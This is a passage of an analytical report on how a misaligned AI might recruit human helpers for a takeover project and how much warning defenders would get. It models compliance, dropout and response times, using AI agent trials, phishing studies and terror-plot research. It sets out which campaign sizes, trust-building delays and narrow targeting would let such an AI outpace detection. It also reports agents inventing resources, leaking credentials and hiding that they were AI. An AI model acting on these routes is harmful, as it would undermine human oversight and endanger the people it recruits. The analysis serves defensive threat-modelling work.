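Picking up litter is almost purely additive. On one day in March 2026, 4,522 volunteers in Austin, Texas, removed 16,150 pounds of trash from the city's parks, or about 3.6 pounds each (Wiseman, 2026, *It's My Park Day Spring 2026 Recap*). Twice as many volunteers would probably have removed up to twice as much, depending on how much trash was left.

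A search for good ideas is closer to a disjunctive task, in which one success is enough. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) studied Climate CoLab, an MIT website where anybody could propose ways to deal with climate change. The researchers offered referral rewards like those of the MIT balloon team. More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link. Of these, 351 joined the site, 57 helped write a proposal and nine won a prize, or about one in 4,000 of those who clicked. Losing nearly everybody did little harm, because the site needed only a few excellent proposals and could ignore the rest.

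The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a set of lecture notes on Steiner's classes of task, points out that a group with a disjunctive task has to recognise its best member. Climate CoLab used expert judges to do this, but an AI would have to judge its helpers' work itself.

Conjunctive tasks are common wherever one person's work depends on another's. The National Academies' *Organizational Linkages* (1994) gives the example of a car factory, where a more productive body shop may not raise the plant's output unless the other operations speed up too.

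A takeover plan would probably contain all three kinds of task. Raising money is additive. Renting a warehouse is disjunctive if any of several hundred owners would do. But the "AI headquarters" Karnofsky imagines needs, at the same time, property, power, working machines and people who keep quiet about it. The project as a whole is therefore conjunctive, even though some of its parts are not.

### One person from each of three groups

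Suppose a project needs one person from each of three groups, of 50, 200 and 1,000 members, and each person has a 1% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance of finding at least one helper in a group of n people is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Size of group | Average number of helpers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |

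The chance of filling all three places is the product of the three individual chances, or about 34%. The AI gains 12.5 helpers on average, yet the project fails about two times in three, usually because nobody in the group of 50 agreed.

The same 1,250 people would be far more useful for other kinds of task. If the project needed any ten of them, it would succeed about 80% of the time. If it needed just one, it would fail about once in 300,000 attempts.

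Approaching a million people outside the three groups would bring in about 10,000 more helpers but leave the chance at 34%. Doubling the compliance rate to 2% would raise the chance to 62%. When a role has only 50 candidates, the AI soon runs out of people to ask, so being more persuasive than a human becomes valuable.

A conjunctive project also takes longer to staff. With the illustrative lognormal latencies used earlier (median 60 days), the first helper of any kind would typically arrive at about day 12. In the one-third of cases where all three places fill, the last would typically fill at about day 73.

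These figures assume that the AI has only one plan. If it had five, each drawing on its own three groups of the same sizes, the chance that at least one plan found everyone it needed would be 88%. Each plan still needs all its helpers, but the AI needs only one of the plans to find them. This is a serious objection to treating the 34% as reassuring. But alternative plans often need the same scarce people. If all five depended on the same group of 50, the chance could not exceed 39%, however large the other groups were.

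### Between a yes and a finished job

The calculation counts everyone who complies as a working helper, which overstates the AI's chances. It also assumes that people in the group of 50 are as likely to agree as anyone else, but if they hold rare access, they probably have more to lose. With a compliance rate of 0.2% in that group and 1% in the other two, the chance of filling all three places falls from 34% to about 8%.

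It is less clear that people who agree easily do worse work. Herley's account of fraud suggests that a filter for credulous people would exclude many capable ones. However, people who joined the Climate CoLab through a paid chain of referrals were much more active than the existing members, and their work was apparently no worse. Duhaime and colleagues found that 16% of these recruits helped write a proposal, compared with 1.6% of other members, and that 4.6% became finalists, compared with about 0.3%. Among those who wrote a proposal, 28% of the recruits and 19% of the others became finalists, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.074). But the project was public and widely admired, and it attracted people who already had something to contribute. A request that talented people would find alarming might attract a very different group.

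Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, provides a small example of a quick hire who turned out badly. An AI agent called Luna manages the shop for its owner, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Human managers also hire people who turn up late, so one case proves little about hasty recruitment. But a shop that opens late can still sell things for the rest of the day, whereas a conjunctive plan might fail altogether if one person missed an appointment.

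Many people who agree to help also drop out before they do anything. In June 2026, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest, organised a free evening event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors, reports more than 70 sign-ups and 15 guests, so at most about one in five of the people who signed up came. Free events often have many no-shows, and accepting an invitation is a weak promise. But keeping this one would have taken only an evening, so it would be surprising if people were much more reliable about promises that could send them to prison.

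Dropout hurts conjunctive projects most. If half of the people who agree in the three-group example fail to follow through, the chance of success falls from 34% to 14%. If only one in five follows through, the chance is about 3%. An additive project with the same dropout would still get half or a fifth of the work done, and the AI could replace the missing people by recruiting more.

Larger groups also need more coordination. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff must stop to train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep in touch with. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible lines of communication and 100 people have 4,950. People building parts that must fit together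 may need many of these lines, while litter pickers need hardly any.

*The Task Space*, a paper on team research, says it is still unclear exactly when groups do better than people working separately, and that much depends on the task. Brooks's argument is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about how much an extra helper adds.

### An AI at the centre

An AI could avoid much of this by acting as the common point of contact. If 100 helpers talk only to the AI, they need 100 lines of communication instead of 4,950. They don't have to trust one another or even know that the others exist. Five capable people who would never have met could work together because each trusted the same AI.

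That would remove the conversations between helpers, but their tasks would still depend on one another. If one person finishes late, the AI has to notice, work out whom the delay affects and tell them in time. In recent trials, the agents often did this badly, though they did some other parts of the job well.

The AI Village held its first public event in June 2025. Its agents, which ran for two hours a day, wanted 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that 23 people came to a San Francisco park. The agents easily found a host. One agent emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed to host, but another agent had already found a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, through a Twitter post.

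Finding a venue went much worse. The agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts. All the agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Around day 20, the staff told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The staff also provided someone to livestream the event. A member of the public pointed out that the agents could book a library room online without phoning.

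The 2026 event took place six days after the first instruction. The agents were newer models, but they also had far more help. AI Digest gave them $1,000 and a week of help from Schiavo, whom it described as an experienced event organiser. She suggested two venues, signed the rental agreement on the first day, did the shopping and ran the evening on site. The agents produced the schedule, the printed material and several interactive web pages. During the event, one agent took 69 seconds to react to its cue and another fell silent twice, until Schiavo suggested improvising. We cannot tell from this how much of the gain in speed came from better models and how much from Schiavo.

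Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village's growth from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. Adding agents doesn't by itself solve the coordination problem. In the 2026 event, two agents sometimes did the same job without noticing, and in 2025 the others wasted time on something one agent had invented.

Andon Market is a longer test, though Andon Labs staff still do much of the managing. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews, chose the stock and arranged for an alarm system. Fortune (2026)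 reports that another Andon Labs agent system, which runs a café, also advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates and made offers by itself. By mid-2026, agents could therefore recruit ordinary staff for lawful jobs.

Keeping track of the staff was harder. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It also lost track of its own attendance policy, so late arrivals continued for months. The Next Web reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and extra training, but etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports 27 late arrivals and no warnings.

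The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) describes how the dismissal came about. A member of Andon Labs' staff prompted Luna to look up the policy, and Luna recommended a formal warning. The staff member then asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", which the company's chief executive later called a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the company carried it out. After five months, $61,186 of the original $100,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment, and spent about as much on the AI.

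The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar at a company he had AI agents run day to day. He told Scientific American that when one of them supervised a human intern, "it went poorly".

In all these trials, the AIs had nothing to hide and people knew that a legitimate organisation was backing them. Andon Labs itself employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. The trials therefore don't show whether people would take instructions from an AI without such backing. They are also a poor guide to how long the agents' weaknesses will last. In 2025, the Village agents couldn't make a phone call, but less than a year later Luna was interviewing people by phone. Lost rotas and forgotten policies look like problems that better memory could fix. Delays while a person does their part are harder to fix, because they don't depend on the AI.

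An AI that talked to every helper could also give all of them away, even in a network where the helpers don't know one another and arresting one reveals little. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which the mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card. They told Cass not to share anything sensitive with a man called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. When George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything, Cass handed over its usernames and passwords and posted them on a public website.

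The network also stops working if somebody switches off the AI, unless another AI can take its place. On the day of the 2026 event, the Village lost one of its agents, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US government directive. The other agents continued its work. A misaligned AI with many copies could presumably do the same, provided that whatever stopped one copy didn't stop them all.

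### Smaller pieces

If an AI splits a project into small, simple pieces, more people are able to do each one, and the AI can give the same piece to several people in case some of them fail. Suppose a project has 20 pieces and each helper has a 50% chance of completing their piece. With one person on each piece, the chance that all 20 get done is about one in a million. With ten people on each, it is 98%. Mass recruitment can therefore make a project reliable even if it needs every piece and individual helpers often fail.

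Assigning several people to each piece of a task works only if enough people could do that piece. If only two people have the key to a door, for example, the AI can't find ten to open it. The calculation also assumes that helpers fail independently, but a mistake in the instructions would affect everyone who followed them.

The Village agents made such a mistake in February 2026 while trying to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another AI-written summary, reports that all their documents for Devoe Park in the Bronx gave the address of a different park three miles away. One agent noticed before the day of the cleanup, and the agents corrected dozens of files. If nobody had noticed, recruiting more volunteers would only have sent more people to the wrong place.

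Cleaning a park is among the easiest kinds of work to divide, and volunteers need no special access. The agents still got only 13 people to sign up in five days, ten for Devoe Park and three for a park in San Francisco. The Austin event had almost 350 times as many volunteers, but it was part of an established programme that people already knew, so the difference reflects reputation and existing networks more than an AI's ability to persuade. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. The volunteers came mostly through social media and online articles, and eventually organised themselves on a public web page.

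Many projects are also hard to divide. Someone has to decide how to split the work, check each result and combine the results. In the Shredder Challenge, saboteurs could undo the volunteers' work because the team had opened the assembly to anyone. An AI that did the checking would need a way to verify physical work from a distance. RentAHuman clients demand photographs as proof, which suggests that people who buy small jobs already expect some workers not to do them. Assigning more people to each piece would make the project more reliable but also easier to discover, because more people could later describe it to the police.

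### One well-placed person

The last reply is that an AI may not need many helpers. In the attack on XZ Utils, for example, the attacker had to win the trust of only one person, Lasse Collin. Recruiting in such a case is disjunctive, because a single success gives the attacker most of what they want.

The trials of AI agents support this reply, at least for harmless projects. In both the park cleanup and the 2026 event, one willing and capable person contributed more than most of the other people put together. One volunteer advertised the cleanup on Tumblr, brought a group of four people and also cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the agents' own event. Schiavo mattered even more to the 2026 event, since the agents could not sign for a venue or attend in person.

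Well-placed people are rare by definition. Suppose 500 people could each do what a plan requires. If each has a 1% chance of complying, an AI that approaches all 500 has a 99% chance of finding at least one who will. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, the chance is 39%, and at 0.01% it is 5%. The danger from a single well-placed helper therefore depends mainly on how often such people comply. Nobody has measured this for serious requests from an AI.

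An AI that needed only one such person could also ignore the rest of the population. It would hold at most a few hundred conversations, which human recruiters could manage too, though an AI could hold them all at once. Its campaign could then look much smaller than one that recruited thousands of people to run errands, even if it was far more dangerous.

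## How approaching many people at once changes warning time

An AI that approaches more people gives more people a chance to report it. In a simple model, reports nearly always reach defenders before a group of helpers has formed, however many people the AI approaches. But as the campaign grows, defenders have less time between the reports and the group forming, and they still need just as long to respond.

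### Warning time and response time

Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook based on her years as a US intelligence analyst, separates strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is a judgement that an attack is probable, and it can come weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning, for example from radar, comes when the attackers are already moving. She notes that even three hours of tactical warning gives political leaders little time to reach a new decision and carry it out.

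Whether a warning comes early enough depends on what defenders must do in response. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) finds that writers on the subject generally agree that a warning must leave somebody time to act. He also describes a US defence model in which leaders' "decision space" shrinks as a threat becomes clearer, so waiting gives them better evidence but fewer options.

*Warning time* runs from when defenders can recognise a recruitment campaign to when the AI gains the capability it seeks. *Response time* is how long defenders take to stop the campaign once they recognise it. They can act in time if the warning time is longer than the response time. Even a month of warning is too little if they need five weeks to respond.

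Response time includes the time it takes to convince whoever has the authority to act. Grabo insists that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", and that it is useless if no action follows. Her main example is the Korean War. American and allied forces first met Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950, which gave them about a month's warning of China's massive offensive. On 15 November, a US intelligence committee issued a judgement that she considers a substantial warning. But when the offensive began, nobody had ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences against a major attack.

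### The race between helpers and reports

Suppose an AI approaches N people on the same day and keeps talking to all of them. Each person becomes a helper at a constant rate of s a day and makes a usable report at a constant rate of d a day. A usable report is one that reaches somebody who could act on it. The chance that the AI gains k helpers before the first report follows in two lines:

1. Helpers arrive at a total rate of Ns and reports at Nd, so the next event is a new helper with probability Ns / (Ns + Nd) = s / (s + d).
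2. With constant rates, earlier events don't change these odds, so the first k events are all new helpers with probability (s / (s + d))^k.

The number of people approached, N, cancels in the first line, so an AI that approaches a million people is no more likely to recruit its helpers before the first report than one that approaches a thousand.

If s = 0.0001 and d = 0.0004, four people report the AI for every one who helps it. The AI then has a 20% chance of gaining one helper before anybody reports it, a 4% chance of gaining two, and about one chance in 100 trillion of gaining 20. These rates are invented, and real ones could be far higher or lower. Over 200 days, they imply that about 2% of the people approached help, about 8% report the approach and the rest do neither.

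*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models terrorist plots as a similar race. Each plot moves toward completion at a constant rate, but undercover agents may detect it first. Kaplan assumes that agents who detect a plot always stop it in time. If the same were true of recruitment, it would only matter whether detection came first, and a large campaign would be no harder to stop than a small one.

Without that assumption, events come faster in a larger campaign. A new helper or a report comes every two days on average when the AI approaches 1,000 people, and every 29 minutes when it approaches 100,000. The odds at each step are the same in both cases.

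Now suppose the AI needs 20 helpers, and defenders recognise the campaign after ten reports and need another 14 days to stop it. On average, the tenth report comes after 10/(Nd) days and the twentieth helper after 20/(Ns) days.

| People approached | 10th report | 20th helper | Warning time | Defenders stop the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | day 25 | day 200 | 175 days | day 39 | 161 days early |
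| 12,500 | day 2 | day 16 | 14 days | day 16 | break-even |
| 100,000 | day 0.25 | day 2 | 1.75 days | day 14.25 | about 12 days late |

In all three campaigns, defenders almost certainly recognise the threat before the AI has the 20 helpers it needs. The chance of 20 helpers arriving before ten reports is about one in 60 million, whatever the value of N. But in the largest campaign, the AI has those helpers less than two days after defenders recognise the threat. By the time defenders stop the campaign, they have received about 570 reports and the AI has gained about 140 helpers. This case fits Karnofsky's guess that there would be warning signs but too little time to act on them, although he reached it in a different way.

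At the break-even point, the warning time equals the response time of 14 days. The warning time is (20/s − 10/d)/N, or 175,000/N days, where N is the number of people approached, so the break-even point is 12,500 people. Chance matters a lot near this point. With 12,500 people, the twentieth helper would arrive between day 11 and day 22 about 90% of the time, so the response could finish before or after that helper arrives.

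A late response may still be worth making. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that the outcomes of warning lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. If defenders took until day 30 to stop the largest campaign, the AI would have almost 300 helpers instead of 140. Some of the 140 may not have done anything yet.

The example assumes that any 20 helpers are enough, which suits work that almost anybody can do. A plan that needed one person from each of several small groups would usually take longer to staff, giving defenders more time.

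### What moves the break-even point

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. A higher break-even number is better for defenders because it means they can stop a larger campaign in time.

| Change to the example | Break-even number of people |
|---|---|
| No change | 12,500 |
| Twice as many people report | 13,400 |
| Defenders recognise the campaign after one report | 14,100 |
| Half as many people help | 26,800 |
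| The response takes 7 days | 25,000 |

Faster recognition makes little difference here. At the original break-even point, defenders spend two days waiting for reports and 14 days responding, so faster recognition can save them at most two days. Recognising the campaign at first contact would raise the break-even number only to about 14,300, while halving the response time would double it.

Reporting still matters. In a campaign of any size, if people made fewer than one report for every two new helpers, the twentieth helper would arrive before the tenth report on average, and there would typically be no warning. Extra reports are very valuable when almost nobody reports, but much less so once reports greatly outnumber helpers.

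Defenders also lose less than one might expect by waiting for several reports. In the campaign with 100,000 people, the tenth report comes only about five hours after the first. With 1,000 people, it comes about 22 days later, but defenders have months to spare. Proctor notes that officials who act too early risk a false alarm, and that some writers think repeated false alarms dull people's reactions. In this example, defenders can avoid many false alarms by waiting for a pattern, but they need to respond quickly once they see one.

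### When winning trust takes time

In the model so far, the AI can gain a helper within minutes of first contact. Suppose instead that the request has a minimum latency of 30 days, because people will agree to it only after getting to know whoever is asking. Helpers then arrive at the same rate as before, but only from day 30.

With 100,000 people approached, the AI now recruits its twentieth helper on day 32. If people can see from the start that something is wrong, reports still begin on the first day, and defenders stop the campaign by about day 14. This case gives the slow-step argument its strongest support, because defenders now act almost 18 days before the twentieth helper is recruited, whereas before they were 12 days late.

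But if the approach looks like an ordinary friendship or business contact until day 28, nobody has a reason to report it before then. The tenth report comes at about day 28.25, and defenders stop the campaign at about day 42, ten days after the twentieth helper. The AI spent as long winning people's trust as before, but defenders got less than four days of warning from that period.

Building guards face a similar problem. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe a "critical detection point", which guards find by working backwards from the moment an intruder would escape, adding up the time each step would take until the total equals their own response time. If the alarm goes off after that point, they will arrive too late.

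In the recruitment example, the twentieth helper arrives on day 32 and the response takes 14 days, so the critical detection point is day 18. The approach has to start looking suspicious slightly before day 18, because ten reports take about six hours to come in. Approaching many more people would move the twentieth helper's arrival closer to day 30 and the critical detection point closer to day 16, but not before those days.

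If the minimum latency were shorter than the response time, say 10 days rather than 14, defenders could not stop a large enough campaign in time even if they recognized it immediately. They would have to start preparing before the AI first contacted anyone.

Slow trust-building therefore gives defenders warning only if they recognise it early enough to respond before it ends. The total time an AI needs to win people over is, by itself, a poor guide to how much warning defenders get.

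Experience with military warning could be misleading here. According to Grabo, the early preparations for an attack are the hardest to hide, because an army has to move large numbers of troops and supplies, often over weeks or months. The last steps, such as issuing the final orders, are much easier to hide, and she warns against expecting better evidence as the attack approaches.

In recruitment, the first clear sign of trouble may be the request itself, because friendly messages are so common. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker spent months winning Lasse Collin's trust, and nobody acted on any warning in that time.

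A company that hosted the conversations might also notice the campaign, because it could see the same unusual opening in thousands of them, even if each looked innocent to the person reading it. But if people trusted a chatbot before the campaign began, there might be no 30-day delay for anybody to observe.

### Constant rates

The model's estimates of how long things take are most open to doubt, while its predictions about the order of events rest on fewer assumptions. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) assumes only that the rates of attack and detection stay in proportion to each other. If the same holds for helpers and reports, the chance of k helpers before the first report is still (s / (s + d))^k, even if both rates rise and fall over time. A period of trust-building breaks this proportion because it delays helpers but may not delay reports.

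Real plots provide some evidence against constant rates. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) uses approximate starting dates from court records and other public sources for 30 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. The plots lasted about 270 days on average, and Kaplan estimates that 95% of such plots last between 33 and 750 days. A model with two successive phases fitted significantly better than one with a single constant rate (p = 0.006). The first phase might be choosing a target and the second arranging and carrying out the attack.

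Plotting an attack isn't the same as being recruited. Of the 35 plots Kaplan originally identified, 28 ended in arrest, so the durations partly reflect how quickly the police worked. The data also leave out plots that people quietly abandoned. But the result is a good reason to try a second phase in the recruitment model too.

Suppose a person must complete two steps before helping, each with a constant rate of 0.001 a day, and reports arrive as before. With 1,000 people, the twentieth helper comes at about day 215, close to the original figure of 200. With 100,000 people, the twentieth helper comes at about day 20, compared with day 2 for a single step. Defenders are now almost six days early, and the break-even number rises from 12,500 to about 200,000.

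The second step matters so much because asking more people saves less time when winning someone over takes several steps. The two versions produce different winners in a large campaign but are hard to tell apart in a small one, so a study of ordinary recruitment could easily miss the difference.

People who are already willing to help would have the opposite effect. If one person in 5,000 would help on the day of first contact, an AI that approached 100,000 people could expect 20 helpers on the first day, however slow everyone else was.

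The model also assumes that the AI can open every conversation at once. If it could start only 167 a day, as in the earlier example of limited capacity, the tenth report would come at about day 17 and the twentieth helper at about day 49. Defenders would finish their response at about day 31, before the AI had enough helpers. The danger that the AI will overtake defenders comes from starting a very large number of conversations within a few days, which not every AI could do.

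### Independent reports

The chance of gaining 20 helpers before the first report was about one in 100 trillion, but this assumes that each person decides independently whether to report. A single cause could stop all of them from reporting. For instance, they might all find the approach innocent, or the only channel for reports might not work. If there is even a 10% chance of something like this, the AI has at least a 10% chance of gaining its 20 helpers before any report.

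Reports also have to reach the same place before anybody can see a pattern. In the campaign with 100,000 people, 40 people report the approach every day. If their reports were spread evenly over 50 police forces that never compared them, the first force to receive ten would typically have them by about day 5. The AI would have had its 20 helpers since day 2. Someone who received all the reports would have recognised the campaign within six hours.

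Connections between people could also help defenders. A public warning might make thousands of people refuse or report the approach on the same day. In the largest campaign, the AI gains about ten helpers a day, so a fully effective warning at the end of the first day would leave it with about ten, half the number it needs. In effect, the warning would cut the response time from 14 days to less than one. The model can't show whether a warning could spread that quickly or whether people would believe it, because both depend on institutions and habits.

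### A response that starts late

In the example, the 14-day response starts as soon as the tenth report arrives. In practice, defenders may first argue about what the reports mean. If they took a week to agree that the campaign was real, they would need 21 days in total, and the break-even number would fall from 12,500 to about 8,300.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes military planners who tried to agree on what a clear warning of war would look like. After more than 90 minutes, their views had if anything moved further apart. A mass recruitment campaign by an AI would be new, so people would probably find it even harder to agree on what one looks like.

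False alarms can delay a response too. Grabo writes that the Dutch had an excellent source in German counterintelligence, who told them nearly every date Hitler set for attacking Western Europe. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. When the source gave a week's notice of the real date in May 1940, the Dutch didn't even put their forces on alert. The Belgians, who had also received many warnings, did. Repeated false alarms can therefore keep people from responding quickly to an early, accurate warning, though they don't always.

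Defenders also have limited staff. Kaplan's *Terror Queues* includes an example with 100 new plots a year and 30 agents. An agent who has detected a plot spends three months on average helping to stop it, and can't look for others in the meantime. On average, half of the agents are busy this way, and the 30 agents together stop 60% of the plots. Later in the paper, agents also follow false leads, which leaves them even less time to find real plots.

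Something similar could happen with reports about an AI. If investigators could check only five reports a day, they could keep up with the campaign that approaches 1,000 people, which produces one report every two or three days. The campaign that approaches 100,000 people produces 40 a day. Confirming ten would take two days instead of six hours, and by then the AI would have its twentieth helper. So a larger campaign isn't always recognized faster, although the model assumes it is. Forty similar reports in a day might convince people before anybody had checked them, but only if somebody was looking at the total.

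### An AI that could choose the number

The model treats N as given, although an AI could choose how many people to approach and might consider the defenders' response time when doing so. Kaplan (2013) addresses the same problem in counterterrorism by calculating how many agents a service needs if terrorists choose the attack rate that suits them best. The recruitment model includes no such opponent, so it can't predict how large a real campaign would be. The figure of 12,500 isn't a safe limit either, because it comes from invented rates and would change with any of them. Defenders who prepared only for very large campaigns would also be unprepared if the AI ran a smaller one.

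## How soon mass approaches are reported, recognised and answered

The recruitment model used invented figures for how often people report an approach and how long defenders take to respond. Nobody has measured either for an AI that recruits people. The nearest evidence comes from phishing emails, from Russian attempts to recruit Ukrainians, and from two incidents in July 2026 in which AI agents under test acted against outsiders. People can report a suspicious message within minutes, but in the best-documented incident a company took more than three weeks to understand a series of alerts in its own systems.

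### How quickly people report phishing

A phishing email poses as a trustworthy message to get the reader to enter a password or open a harmful file. Criminals often send the same email to many people at once, so phishing is the best-measured kind of mass approach. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment at a large logistics, finance, transport and IT company. Over 15 months from July 2019, more than 14,000 employees received simulated phishing emails during their normal work and could report anything suspicious by pressing a button.

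On average, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues sent their emails at random times, so they could only estimate how fast people would report a real mass mailing. They estimate that if one reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate seems slightly optimistic. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that soon, the chance that at least one does is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. The chance of at least one report within half an hour is at least 94%, even with only eight reports.

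The model assumed that about 8% of the people approached would report the approach within 200 days. A similar or larger share of people report phishing, and about a third of those reports arrive in the first half hour. If an AI approached 100,000 people and its approach were as easy to recognise as phishing, defenders would receive about 800 reports in the first five minutes. In the model, it took six hours for them to receive ten.

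The model also assumed four reports for every helper, which is a little high compared with this experiment. Each of the company's eight different emails drew between 832 and 2,538 reports, so employees must have made between about 8,400 and 18,600 reports in total. They did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 4,885 times. That is between 1.7 and 3.8 reports for every dangerous act, and some of the emails carried a warning that made such acts rarer.

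Fast reports don't prevent the first losses. The median time to fall for a phishing email is 49 seconds, according to DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, only 6% of those who did something dangerous, and had not been told that the email was a test, reported it immediately, so defenders would hear mostly from people who had refused.

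Approaches by email may also be easier to resist than others. Verizon (2026) found that simulated attacks by phone call or text message had a 40% higher median success rate than those by email. PhishingBox, a company that sells anti-phishing training, puts the rates at about 2% for calls and texts and 1.4% for email. It points out that a caller can put someone under pressure and adapt to their answers, which an AI in conversation could also do.

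### Why a friendly conversation may go unreported

An employee can judge a phishing email in seconds, has a button for reporting it and feels no obligation to the sender. Somebody in a long, friendly conversation may have nothing to report until the other side makes a request. By then they may like whoever is asking, feel embarrassed that they trusted the other side, or prefer to stop replying. If the request comes from a chatbot they use every day, they may also not know where to report it.

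Russian intelligence services try to recruit Ukrainians online to commit arson or sabotage, and Ukraine's security service (the SSU or SBU) runs a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram where people can report these approaches. The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By late February 2026 it had received over 18,000, an adviser to the head of the service told LB.ua (2026). That is an average of roughly 42 reports a day between those dates, about as many as the model's largest campaign produced.

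The figures show that people will report recruitment attempts in large numbers, at least during a war and after a national advertising campaign. The reporting rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many Ukrainians were approached but didn't report it. The increase in reports could come from more recruitment, more publicity or both.

Many people probably do keep quiet, for several reasons. Ukrainian police say that recruiters work through job channels and personal relationships and raise their demands gradually (Euromaidan Press, *From “easy money” to murder*, 2026). By the time a request is plainly criminal, the person may already have done something they would have to admit to the police. The SSU also warns that recruiters blackmail people by threatening them with prosecution over an invented offence. Other recruiters claim to be officers of the security service itself (SSU, 2026), and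 anyone who believes them has little reason to contact the authorities.

Phishing data are a poor guide to how early people would recognise an AI that spent weeks winning their trust, because phishing emails contain the dangerous request from the start.

### Finding one campaign among many reports

Even when people report quickly, most of what they report is harmless. Employees in the phishing experiment also reported 7,191 emails that the researchers had not sent. Of these, 3,531 were legitimate and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so 82% contained no attack. An automatic filter handled most of the reports and left the IT staff with 689 decisions over the 15 months, or about 1.5 a day.

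That is little work for a company with 21,000 people using the button, but in a country of 30 million people who reported at the same rate, staff would have to judge more than 2,000 cases a day by hand. Many reports about an AI recruiter would also look like reports of ordinary fraud or odd jobs. In *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*, the SSU asks Ukrainians to report any stranger who offers easy money or wants them to deliver an unknown parcel or photograph a building. Swindlers and legitimate clients make such offers too.

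A single report can expose many phishing emails if they resemble one another and the company can search all its own mail. In the last five months of the experiment, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. By searching for emails like the reported ones, Lain and colleagues found 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, or about 114 each. But an AI could write a different message to every person, and police who receive a report can't search everyone else's messages for similar ones.

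Someone who sees many approaches at once has a better chance of recognising a mass approach. One AI agent built up a record of accepted contributions to open-source projects, then emailed maintainers of such projects to offer paid consulting. It didn't disclose that it was an AI until it wrote to Nolan Lawson, an engineer at the security firm Socket, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Each recipient could have taken the email for an ordinary sales pitch, but Socket connected the emails to the contributions in its account of the case. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, of the software company Datadog, describe a system that checks nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week. It helped them find attacks on two of the company's projects by an AI agent that was also targeting other projects.

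The company that runs a chatbot could see even more. Suppose it handles 100 million conversations a day and has a classifier that catches 90% of recruitment attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. On an ordinary day, the classifier flags about 100,000 innocent conversations. If an AI then opens 100,000 recruitment conversations, the total rises to about 190,000, and staff could notice the jump that day even without knowing which flags were correct. A campaign of 500 conversations would add only about 450 flags, an increase of less than 0.5%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

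These figures are invented, but the difference between large and small campaigns doesn't depend much on them. A company that looks for sudden changes across all its conversations should be good at noticing an AI that approaches a huge number of people, but much worse at noticing one that approaches the few hundred people with a particular kind of access.

AI companies publish reports of misuse they have stopped, but these give limited information about delay. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that in mid-September it had detected a state-backed hacking campaign that used its Claude models. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Those ten days measure the response but exclude the time the attackers had worked unnoticed. Such reports also cover only the campaigns that a company caught.

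A provider might not have any messages to check, either. An AI that had copied itself to other servers could contact people by email or through encrypted apps, whose operators can't read the messages. If the recruiter were a company's own chatbot, the company might be using copies of the same AI to check the chatbot's conversations.

### A warning from a bystander

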